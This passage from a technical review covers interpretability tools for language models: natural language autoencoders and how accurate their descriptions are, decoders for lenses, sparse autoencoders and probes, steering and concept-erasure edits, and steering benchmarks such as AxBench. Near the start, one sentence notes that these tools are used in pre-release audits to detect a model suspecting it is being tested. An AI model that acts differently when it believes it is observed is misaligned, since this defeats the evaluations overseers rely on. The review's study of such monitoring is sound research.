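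To look for false statements, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims that it could check against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for testing individual claims. Repetition was a more practical guide, since claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

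Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other methods. The company does this when it uses NLAs to audit models before release and to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested.

Lek and colleagues evaluated the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A separate language model used the descriptions to answer questions about the text and to pick its true continuation from ten candidates. Another checked every claim against the text:

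| Target model | Questions about the text | True continuation | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The last column includes any claim that the text neither states nor implies, and some of these could be correct accounts of the model's own reasoning. But many are clear errors. For a text about a singer's stage name and real name, one description got the topic right but gave three different real names, all wrong.

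In their own training runs, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed flat. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the two groups used different models and definitions. Better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful in either case.

Denamganaï asked whether a reader can tell a true account of a conversation from false versions that change one or two details. A score of 0 percent means the description helps no more than one from another conversation, and 100 percent means the reader always ranks the true account first. A language model that read the NLA's descriptions scored 12 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Given the transcript, it scored 92 to 100 percent. An activation oracle's answers did little better than the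 NLA's descriptions, at 19 percent, and the logit lens reached at most 7 percent. Recognising which conversation a description came from was much easier, with scores of 58 to 74 percent for Qwen, which fits the distinction between identifying and describing.

That test favors the transcript, which contains the answer. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which readers can't determine from the transcript alone. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. So when an NLA's description omits something, that is weak evidence that the activation lacks it.

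Bazzani and Mossing report a more favourable result, though Mossing also worked on the original NLA. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions revealed knowledge that the model did not report when asked directly. The advantage may be limited to weaker models, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

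All the scores Bazzani and Mossing tracked rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. But by round 500, the descriptions had become worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction was still improving. This information may be less useful for rebuilding the activation than other things the verbaliser could write.

They also tried rewarding claims that a judge model could confirm. When they did this throughout training, false claims became rarer, but the descriptions became vague. One mentioned only a "likely university setting", without naming a university or club. Applying the reward only in the last 50 rounds made the claims substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

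### The cost of a description

Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript requires generating 5 million tokens, which is about the limit of what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider practical. An SAE or a probe needs only a few matrix multiplications per token.

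Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation needed by averaging the activations over a window of up to 256 tokens and describing the average. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread across the tokens, as with probes that average over tokens. When Qwen3-8B had invented a fact, wider windows made the descriptions more likely to reveal this, until the window extended beyond the invented passage. A secret word that showed up mainly at the start of the reply became harder to find each time the window widened. Training the NLA on averaged activations as well as single ones recovered part of that loss.

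## Turning an edited feature back into an activation

Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders learn during training to map edited features z′ back to an activation x′. For the lenses and probes, we have to derive this map from the vectors they use to read activations.

### The lenses

Suppose we want to raise token A's score in the toy model from 2 to 6 and leave B and C alone. The requested scores are (6, 1, 3). Again, no activation has these scores, since A's and B's must add up to C's. The usual answer is least squares, which picks the activation whose scores have the smallest total squared distance from the request. To raise token i's score by δ, it gives

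x′ = x + δ (W_UᵀW_U)⁻¹ w_i

where w_i is token i's row of W_U, written as a column. The matrix (W_UᵀW_U)⁻¹W_Uᵀ is the pseudoinverse of W_U, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix with more rows than columns.

For token A, the formula adds 4 × (0.67, −0.33), so x′ = (4.67, −0.33) and the scores are 4.67, −0.33 and 4.33. Each score misses the request by 1.33, but A now ranks first. Adding 4 times A's own row instead would give A the requested score of 6, but the activation would be (6, 1), which gives C a score of 7 and keeps it in first place. Adding a token's row is the shortest edit that raises its score by a given amount, while the pseudoinverse gives the edit that brings the full set of scores closest to the request.

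The shortfall is much worse in a real vocabulary, which has far more scores than dimensions. In least squares, the fractions of the requested increase that the tokens receive always add up to d, the number of dimensions. In the toy model, each of the three tokens receives two thirds, for a total of 2. In GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions, the average token receives 768/50,257, or about 1.5 percent. This probably explains some extreme settings in Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, which set the chosen token's score to a multiple of the highest score. The multiples ranged from 50 to 130 on GPT-2 small, but only from 0.5 to 19 on Llama 2 7B, where the average token receives about 13 percent.

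Bhalla and colleagues also used a low-rank version of the pseudoinverse, because W_U is often ill-conditioned, meaning that the token rows barely vary in some directions. Take two tokens with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). To raise the second score by 1 without changing the first, we have to add (0, 10) to the activation, a very large edit for such a small change in score. A low-rank pseudoinverse ignores directions like this one and instead adds about (0.5, 0.03), which raises both scores by roughly half a point. But decoding then also discards whatever the activation held in the ignored directions, so unchanged scores no longer decode to x.

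The tuned lens computes W_U(Ax + b), so the matrix to invert is W_U A. The vector b drops out, because it adds the same amount to the scores before and after the edit. If A has an inverse, the edit becomes

x′ = x + δ A⁻¹(W_UᵀW_U)⁻¹ w_i

This is the logit lens edit, expressed in the earlier layer's coordinates. In the earlier rotation example, the middle layer holds (−1, 2), and the matrix A turns it into (2, 1). To raise token A's score by 4 at that layer, we add (1.33, 2.67) and get (0.33, 4.67). The lens turns this into (4.67, −0.33), as before. When the matrix A shrinks some direction almost to zero, A⁻¹ magnifies it, so Bhalla and colleagues use the pseudoinverse of the combined map here too.

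The Jacobian lens has an equally large set of token vectors, but Gurnee and colleagues don't invert the whole set in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. To promote a token, they add its reading vector, which is the corresponding row of W_U J. Apart from normalisation, this row is the average gradient of the token's present and later scores. A short step along it therefore raises those scores fastest on average, but it can also change the scores of other tokens.

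### Sparse autoencoders and the part they miss

An SAE already has a decoder, but there are two ways to use it:

x′ = W_dec z′ + b_dec (error dropped)

x′ = x + W_dec(z′ − z) (error kept)

The two results always differ by x − x̂, the reconstruction error. In the earlier example, an SAE that kept only the highest score rebuilt (2, 1) as (1.5, 1.5) from its third feature, with an error of (0.5, −0.5). Switching that feature off gives (0, 0) if we drop the error and (0.5, −0.5) if we keep it.

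Keeping the error limits the edit to what we meant to change. If z′ equals z, the model runs exactly as before. But the error may contain part of the concept we want to remove. In the example, the leftover (0.5, −0.5) still favours token A over token B. Dropping the error removes this leftover and everything else the SAE failed to reconstruct. Any change in the output then combines the effects of the edit and the poor reconstruction, so we should compare the edited model with one running on x̂ rather than x.

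Makelov and colleagues keep the error. To make an activation from one prompt resemble one from another, they subtract some of the first prompt's active features from the original activation and add some of the second's. They also test the dictionary by replacing the activation with an average vector plus the error, and comparing the result with using the average vector alone. If the model can still do the task when the error is included, the dictionary has missed information the model uses for the task.

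Bhalla and colleagues drop it. They report the length of the error divided by the length of x, before any edit:

| Decoder | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.52 | 0.00005 | 0.22 |
| Tuned lens | Not given | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| SAE | 0.38 | Not given | 1.64 |

The SAE for GPT-2 small did worse than a decoder that always returned zero, which would score 1. Text generated from the unedited reconstructions was still generally as coherent as normal text. Normalisation may partly explain this. A reconstruction that points the right way but is 2.64 times the correct length also has an error of 1.64, and later blocks normalise it before using it. The comparison between methods plotted success against the size of the edit, which included the error. This put SAEs at a disadvantage, since on GPT-2 small they had moved the activation by more than its own length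 before anyone changed a feature.

Clamping a feature, which means setting it to a fixed value, doesn't guarantee that the encoder will output that value for the edited activation. With the same SAE, suppose we clamp the first feature, whose direction is (1, 0), from 0 to 3 and keep the error. The activation becomes (5, 1), and the encoder's scores are now 5, 1 and 4.24. The encoder outputs 5 for the first feature instead of 3 because the activation already had a component of 2 in that direction, even though the encoder had given the feature a value of 0. The third feature is no longer active.

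### Reading directions and writing directions

Many SAEs use different vectors to read and write the same feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that both can be correct directions for the feature. If the writing vectors for "cat" and "happy" are (1, 0) and (1, 1), a text with 2 units of "cat" and 1 of "happy" has the activation (3, 1). The reading vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) recover the values 2 and 1 exactly, although the writing vectors are far from perpendicular. Accurate reading depends on each feature's writing vector being perpendicular, or nearly so, to the other features' reading vectors.

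Using the same vector to read and write a feature causes errors in this example. If we read "cat" with its writing vector, we get 3 instead of 2. If we add its reading vector (1, −1) to the activation, "cat" rises by 2 but "happy" falls by 1.

Probes often have this problem, because a classifier's weights do more than point from one class to the other. Suppose activations with and without a concept differ on average by (1, 0), and that within each class the two coordinates have variance 1 and covariance 0.8. The covariance matrix is

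Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

and the best linear classifier has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (2.78, −2.22)

The second coordinate has the same average in both classes but shares most of its noise with the first, so subtracting it from the first cancels some of that noise. The cosine between w and the class difference is only 0.78.

Adding 0.22w to an activation raises the probe's score as much as adding (1, 0) does. But it raises the first coordinate by only 0.61 and lowers the second by 0.49, although the concept doesn't involve the second coordinate. A later layer that uses only the first coordinate therefore receives about 60 percent of the intended change, even though the probe's score indicates that the edit fully succeeded.

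*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem in brain recordings. In its simplest example, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so both sensors get equally large weights. In another example, a sensor with no information about the class gets twice the weight of the sensor that has it. A surgeon who used such weights to locate brain activity could cut in the wrong place.

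They give a way to convert the weights, or "filter", into a "pattern" that shows where the signal appears. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it in this form:

a = Σ_X w

where Σ_X is the covariance of the data. In the example above, multiplying w by the covariance matrix gives back (1, 0). Among all edits that raise the probe's score by a given amount, w is the shortest in ordinary length, and the pattern is the shortest relative to how much activations normally vary in each direction. This is a good reason to steer with the difference between the class averages even when another vector classifies better.

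### Writing directions that spare other concepts

The pattern comes from how activations vary, but one can also start from the output and look for an edit that changes only one property of the next word. Lee and colleagues note that many papers simply assume the linear representation hypothesis to justify both probes and steering vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) connects the two.

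They take a concept such as male to female and average the differences between the unembedding rows of word pairs such as "king" and "queen". This gives a reading direction, g. The writing direction should increase the reading for gender and leave the reading for any independent concept, such as capitalisation, unchanged. Park and colleagues assume that independent concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Learning that a random word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this assumption they derive the writing direction

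Cov(γ)⁻¹ g

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding rows. They call the corresponding way of measuring angles the causal inner product, ⟨g, h⟩ = gᵀCov(γ)⁻¹h, under which independent concepts are perpendicular. The derivation leaves a family of such products open, and they chose the simplest one without a principle to single it out.

Haufe and colleagues multiply by the covariance matrix of the activations, while Park and colleagues multiply by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the token rows. Park and colleagues' result is much closer to the lens decoder. If the token rows average to zero, W_UᵀW_U is Cov(γ) times the vocabulary size, so the pseudoinverse and the causal inner product give the same direction.

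In a test on LLaMA-2 7B, adding the gender direction after prompts such as "Long live the" raised the score of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the score of "King" relative to "king". At the highest strength, the five most likely words were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women".

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), which shares all three authors with the earlier paper, criticises this test because probabilities can change a great deal while particular differences between scores stay fixed. It calls adding a probe's vector to an activation a "type mismatch", since a probe measures activations and is not itself an activation.

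Adding a probe's vector to an activation can change the probabilities of words unrelated to the probe's feature. In the toy model, let A be "mother", B "father" and C "friend". The score for "mother" minus the score for "father" is an exact probe for gender, with the reading direction (1, −1). At the activation (2, 1), the three words have probabilities of 24, 9 and 67 percent. Adding twice the probe's vector gives (4, −1), which makes "mother" about 150 times as likely as "father". It also cuts "friend" from 67 to 27 percent, though "friend" has no gender. The activation (5.69, 0.69) gives the same ratio of "mother" to "father" as (4, −1) but keeps "friend" at 67 percent.

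Their method, dual steering, finds this second activation. It takes many small steps Δx, each of which solves

Cov(γ | x) Δx = εw

Here w is the probe's vector and ε is a small number. The covariance weights each token's row by the token's current probability, whereas the causal inner product weights every token in the vocabulary equally. Park and colleagues prove that, among all activations with a given probe score, dual steering finds the one whose output distribution is closest to the original in KL divergence. If the model is almost certain of a few words, their rows may not vary in the direction of the concept, and the equation then has no solution. Adding a small multiple of the identity to the covariance matrix fixes this, but the edit then first spreads probability to other words.

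One experiment on Gemma-3-4B steered from the plain form of a verb to the third person. Ordinary steering shifted much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it from "maintain" to "maintains". Across the experiments, dual steering preserved the unrelated part of the output better. Ordinary steering often did well too when the vector was the difference between class averages, which fits the argument for patterns over filters. All of this concerns the last layer, where softmax follows directly. It is an open question how to extend dual steering to the middle layers, where most steering takes place.

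The choice of decoder strongly affects the direction of an edit. Bhalla and colleagues compared the direction of x′ − x across methods for the same ten topics. The two lenses gave very similar directions to each other, and probes gave very similar directions to steering vectors. SAE edits somewhat resembled probe edits but were nearly perpendicular to lens edits, even when all of them succeeded. They suggest that the lenses find directions for words the model is about to write, while the other methods tend to find directions for words it has already read.

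### Five kinds of edit

Given a writing direction, one can change an activation in several ways:

| Edit | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add a vector | x′ = x + αv | Shifts every activation by the same amount |
| Clamp a feature to c | x′ = x + (c − z_i)d_i, where d_i is the feature's decoder column | Replaces the feature's current value in the sum |
| Project a direction out | x′ = x − (u·x)u, where u has length 1 | Sets the component along u to zero |
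| Erase a concept (LEACE) | x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ) | Makes the class averages equal |
| Swap two coordinates | x′ = x + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺x | Exchanges the amounts of two concepts |

Adding a negative multiple of a concept's vector can overshoot. If an activation has only 1 unit of the concept, subtracting 3 leaves −2, which the model may process as the opposite concept. Projecting out the vector avoids this because it always leaves exactly zero units of the concept.

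Zero along one direction does not mean that the concept has gone, however. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, aims to hide a concept from every linear probe, including probes that nobody has trained yet. In its formula, μ is the average activation and Σ is now the covariance of all the activations together. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the direction linked to the concept, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a concept with two classes. In that case the formula simplifies to

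x′ = x − Δ · (w·(x − μ)) / (w·Δ)

where Δ is the difference between the class averages and w is the best linear classifier. LEACE therefore reads with the filter and writes with the pattern.

The example with the correlated coordinates shows the benefit. Let the two classes be equally common and Gaussian, with averages of (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), so that the best linear probe starts with an accuracy of 80 percent:

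| Method | (2, 1) becomes | Best new linear probe | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out w | (1.27, 1.59) | 59% | 0.37 |
| Project out Δ | (0, 1) | 50% | 1.25 |
| LEACE | (0.8, 1) | 50% | 0.61 |

Projecting out w makes the original probe useless, but a newly trained one still beats chance. Projecting out Δ hides the concept from all linear probes but deletes the whole first coordinate. LEACE replaces that coordinate with 0.8 times the second one, the value one would predict without knowing the class. This makes the class averages equal with about half the change. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that projecting out the class difference is the same as LEACE when the activations have an average of zero, equal variances and no correlations, which is rarely true of a language model. It also describes a version that switches the classes instead of merging them. In the simplified formula,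 this means subtracting the last term twice, which turns (2, 1) into (−0.4, 1).

If you know the label of each activation, a smaller edit is enough. The original paper, *LEACE* (2023), derives a variant that shifts each class by the difference between its average and the overall average. An activation of (2, 1) from the first class would become (1.5, 1). But the ordinary formula needs labels only for fitting, so it can run on new, unlabeled text.

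LEACE's guarantee is narrower than "no linear probe can find the concept". *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a probe can have a high AUROC even when its average score is the same for both classes. If a probe always scores 0 on one class, and on the other scores 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise, both averages are 0 but the AUROC is 0.9. The averages can also match over the whole dataset but differ within one topic, so a probe trained on that topic alone may still work. Nonlinear classifiers and the model's later layers can also use differences other than the average.

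Swapping two concepts is useful when deleting one would leave the model with nothing to work on. The edit replaces the activation x with x + V(σ(c) − c), where the columns of V are the writing vectors of the two concepts, c = V⁺x holds the amounts of the two concepts in x, V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and σ exchanges the two amounts. For example, if the vectors are the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, the activation (2, 1, 5) has c = (2, 1), and the edit turns it into (1, 2, 5). The part of x perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

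Gurnee and colleagues use this edit with pairs of J-lens vectors. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, its answer was "Soccer". Swapping the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every token changed the answer to "Rugby". Using only two vectors also avoids a problem with the full set, which has more vectors than the activation has dimensions. An activation can be written as a sum of the full set in many ways, so the amount of any one concept is not well defined.

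When the two vectors overlap, the amounts in c differ from the scores. With the toy vectors (1, 0) for A and (1, 1) for C, the activation (2, 1) is the sum of the two vectors, so both amounts are 1. Swapping the amounts therefore changes nothing, even though A's score is 2 and C's is 3.

### Activations the model never produces

A decoder returns an activation for any list of features, including combinations that no text would produce. The length of the edit is only a rough guide to how abnormal the result is. With the covariance matrix from the probe example and an average of zero, one can measure distance in units of normal variation:

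distance = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x)

The activation (2, 1) has a distance of 2.2. Adding (1, 1) raises this to 3.1, while adding (1, −1), an edit of the same length, raises it to 5. The coordinates normally rise and fall together, so an edit that moves them in opposite directions soon produces activations unlike any the later layers received in training.

The formulas in this section guarantee at most what a lens or probe will read from x′, not what the remaining layers will do with it. Even an accurate linear description of a model can fail when the input changes slightly. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) froze the nonlinear parts of a model at their values for one text and obtained a set of matrices that reproduces the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million. The matrices are different for every text, and they stop being accurate even for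 nearby inputs, because changing the input also changes the attention patterns and the MLP gates.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that their edits are reasonable even if the results are abnormal, because the model's own blocks also work by adding vectors to the residual stream. This is a fair defence of adding a vector of ordinary size, but it doesn't cover vectors much larger than any that the blocks add.

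Edits that are too strong make a model repeat itself. This happened with every method at the highest strengths that Bhalla and colleagues tried. When the target was yoga, the lenses produced strings of "Yoga", a steering vector produced "initially" over and over, and a probe repeated "the one and only". Less severe damage can leave the grammar intact. After an SAE edit for religion, one model wrote that "the piano is actually a Christian Muslim".

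Normalisation is one likely cause of the repetition. If we add 100 × (1, 0) to the toy activation (2, 1), RMSNorm turns the result into (1.41, 0.01). The same edit to a very different activation, (−3, 5), gives (1.41, 0.07). The next block receives nearly the same input in both cases, with almost no information about the text, so it tends to give the same output at every position. If the repeated word fits the feature's label, the direction was probably right and the edit too large. An unrelated word is weak evidence about the feature, since many large vectors could have the same effect.

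## Choosing an edit and measuring what it does

A formula for an edit leaves open which feature to change, at which layer and token positions, and how strongly. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues made the best-known edit of a language model in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They found an SAE feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and clamped it to ten times its highest normal value. When they asked the model about its physical form, it normally replied that it was an AI and had none, but with the feature clamped it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

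One vivid case cannot show how often such edits work, or whether another method would have done better. The case also illustrates why counting mentions of a concept is not enough to judge an edit, since a model that describes itself as a bridge mentions the bridge constantly but is a poor assistant. A useful edit introduces the concept and leaves the model able to answer the question.

### Success, coherence and edit distance

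Bhalla and colleagues measured three quantities:

- The intervention success rate is the share of outputs in which the chosen concept appears.
- Coherence is a rating of the output's grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt.
- The normalised edit distance is ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖, the length of the change divided by the length of the original activation.

The language model Llama 3.1 8B rated coherence. As a check, people blindly rated 100 outputs from each model under study, and their ratings correlated with Llama's at 0.71 to 0.94. Perplexity, which needs no judge, was a poor substitute. After twenty copies of "yoga", a language model assigns a high probability to another, so useless repetition gets a good score.

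The edit distance is necessary because the strength setting α multiplies something different in each method. These are the values that Bhalla and colleagues tried on GPT-2 small:

| Method | What α multiplies | Values of α |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The highest token score | 50 to 130 |
| Tuned lens | The highest token score | 20 to 40 |
| Sparse autoencoder | The highest feature value | 3 to 6 |
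| Probe | The probe's weight vector | 150 to 350 |
| Steering vector | The difference between class averages | 2 to 10 |

Probes and steering vectors both add αv to the activation, but their values of α differ by a factor of 35 or more because α does not account for the length of v. Even the same setting can produce edits of different sizes. The previous section gave two ways to request an increase of 4 in token A's score at the toy activation (2, 1), which has a length of 2.24. The pseudoinverse adds (2.67, −1.33), which gives an edit distance of 1.33 when the edit's length is divided by the activation's. Adding 4 times A's own row gives an edit distance of 1.79.

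Two edits of the same length can lower coherence by very different amounts. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests, even the smallest lens edits lowered it noticeably, while the other methods could move the activation just as far with less harm. But the lens edits also succeeded more often at the same distance, so it is most useful to compare the coherence of different methods at the same success rate.

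### Ten topics and 210 prompts

Bhalla and colleagues chose ten topics that are easy to detect in a text: beauty, chess, coffee, dogs, football, New York, pink, San Francisco, snow and yoga. They wrote 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", whose answers could plausibly mention any of these topics. A request to solve an integral would have been unsuitable because a correct answer would have no reason to mention them. They edited GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, generated 30 tokens for each prompt, and counted an edit as successful if the topic's word or phrase appeared in the output.

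The success rate rose with the size of the edit and then levelled off. At a given edit distance, the two lenses generally succeeded most often, except on Gemma 2 2B, where the comparison included ReFT-r1. That method trains one vector per concept for both detection and steering. Among outputs within one point of normal coherence, the logit lens succeeded about 50 percent of the time and the tuned lens about 60 percent. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits to succeed reasonably often, and those edits reduced coherence more.

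The probes' weakness is striking because each one classified its training and test sentences with 100 percent accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues blame spurious correlations in the training data, 200 pairs of sentences, most of them written by ChatGPT. Steering vectors made from the same pairs had the same weakness.

Prompting the model to talk about the topic did better than every edit. The researchers could do this with every model except GPT-2 small, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The prompted models kept their normal coherence, and their success rate approached 100 percent if they wrote for long enough.

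They also tried three harder concepts on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B: religious references, gendered language and French. For religion and gender, they used the logit lens to edit ten tokens at once, such as "Christ", "Allah" and "holy". They could not use the logit lens for French because it is a property of the whole text and has no token of its own. Prompting again generally did best, especially for French, and none of the other methods did well on every concept and model. Logit lens edits worked religion into the answers most naturally. In one output about being outdoors, the model described taking pictures of "God's beautiful creation". Many SAE edits led to repetition or nonsense.

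### Did the test favour the lenses?

An edit counted as a success if the word appeared, and lens edits are designed to raise a word's score. An SAE edit that made a model write about espresso and baristas without using the word "coffee" would count as a failure. Close to the last layer, a lens edit does little more than raise one token's logit, which requires no representation of coffee. An experiment on GPT-2 small fits this explanation. With α held constant, the lenses succeeded far more often in late layers, while SAEs and probes did about equally well in most layers.

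Some of the SAE features were also unsuitable. The closest match for football in Gemma's SAE covered both football and baseball, and the closest for yoga concerned instructions for poses. GPT-2's SAE had no feature for either topic. The "coffee" feature, which responded to beans, also had a misleading label. These problems matter to anyone using the SAEs, but they are faults in the labels and the dictionary's coverage, and a better-chosen feature might have worked.

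Reconstruction error only partly explains how well a method steers. It seriously hurt the SAE on GPT-2 small, but on Gemma 2 2B the logit lens had a larger error than the SAE and still steered better.

SAE edits and lens edits are nearly at right angles, which is another reason not to rank them by one score. If the lenses change which word comes next and SAEs change what the model represents about the text so far, a count of words in the next 30 tokens mostly measures the first effect. The experiment shows that lenses are good at making a model use a particular word, but not that they capture the concept better, and their advantage was much less consistent on the harder concepts. Prompting's lead is more secure because it beat the lenses on a test that suited them.

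### AxBench

A larger test appeared in January 2025, when Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts for each layer they studied. They used two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B, both trained to follow instructions, and left out the lenses. For each concept, the procedure was:

1. Take the concept's description from the published labels of an SAE feature.
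2. Have GPT-4o-mini write 72 replies that include the concept, and collect 72 ordinary replies from the model under study.
3. Fit each method to these examples, if it needs training.
4. Steer the model while it answers ten everyday instructions, at 14 strengths.
5. Have a judge model rate each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency.
6. Choose the best strength on five of the instructions, and report the score on the other five.

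The score for a reply is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A fluent and relevant reply that ignores the concept has ratings of 0, 2 and 2. Its ordinary average would be 1.33, but its harmonic mean is 0, so a method cannot make up for missing the concept by writing well. A separate test measured how well each method detects the concept in text. The main results, averaged over the four layers, were:

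| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned edits to activations) | Not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added matrices) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen by detection accuracy | 0.917 | 0.157 |
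| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The low scores mean that most edits produced replies with a zero on at least one rating. A reply with no zeros scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most 16.5 percent of the SAE-steered replies had no zeros. For prompting, between 45 and 89 percent had none. Prompting also gained most from a larger model, with its score rising from about 0.7 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model.

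A method's detection accuracy barely predicted how well it steered. The difference between class averages steered more than twice as well as the probe, although both used the same examples and detected concepts equally well. One would expect this gap if a classifier's weights also cancel noise, which would make them a poor direction for steering. Spurious correlations in the data cannot easily explain the gap, because they would affect both methods. Choosing an SAE feature by its detection accuracy raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

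GPT-4o-mini wrote the example replies with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so a vector fitted to the two sets may partly capture the difference between the two models' writing styles. A classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.914, which suggests that the two sets are easy to tell apart.

AxBench takes its concepts from SAE labels, so every concept has a feature, but a wrong label puts only the SAE at a disadvantage. Every trained method learns from examples written to match the label, while the SAE has to steer with a feature that may represent something else. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the SAEs' result. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that the concepts are often very narrow. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench measures side effects only on fluency and instruction-following,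 so an edit could get full marks even if it made the model worse at arithmetic or more willing to help with a crime.

### Choosing features by their effects

If the labels are at fault, better features might already be in the dictionary. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, looked for them by testing what each feature does to the output. They applied the logit lens to a feature's writing direction and kept the top 20 tokens. Then they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," raised the feature to a high value, and found the token from this list that the model now ranked highest. With r for that token's rank, p for its probability and |V| for the size of the vocabulary, they computed

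(1 − r/|V|) × p

The output score is this quantity minus its value without the edit. For a token ranked near the top of a large vocabulary, the first factor is almost 1, so the score is roughly the probability that the edit gives to one of the expected words. Computing it needs one run of the model per feature and no labelled data.

They also defined an input score, the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on the same list of 20. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was only 0.000005. At high strength, it made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". At moderate strength, it led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

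Among features sampled from every layer of the two Gemma models, those in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores, while high output scores appeared mainly in the last third. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often promoted a word that usually accompanies the expected one. For example, a feature for "contact" produced "lenses". A feature labelled from its inputs therefore often can't be used to steer the model.

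When Arad and colleagues removed features with low output scores, the rest produced the expected words two to three times as often. This is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success used the same 20 tokens. Their rerun of AxBench is better evidence, since there a judge decides whether the concept is present. The table gives steering scores on Gemma 2 9B, with the other methods' scores taken from Wu and colleagues:

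| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Filtering clearly helped, but at layer 31 three quarters of the improvement over the original result came from the rerun alone. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the rerun's gain. They did not rerun the other methods, whose scores might have risen too, so the claim that SAEs overtook ReFT-r1 at layer 31 is weak. Filtering also drops the concepts whose features fail the test, whereas the other methods had to steer towards all 500 concepts.

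Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They ran posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange through Gemma 2 9B and matched each SAE feature to the tags users had given the posts. A feature received the label "baseball" if it was active on many tokens in posts with that tag and on few elsewhere. They kept the 50 best matches for each forum and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the SAE features then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

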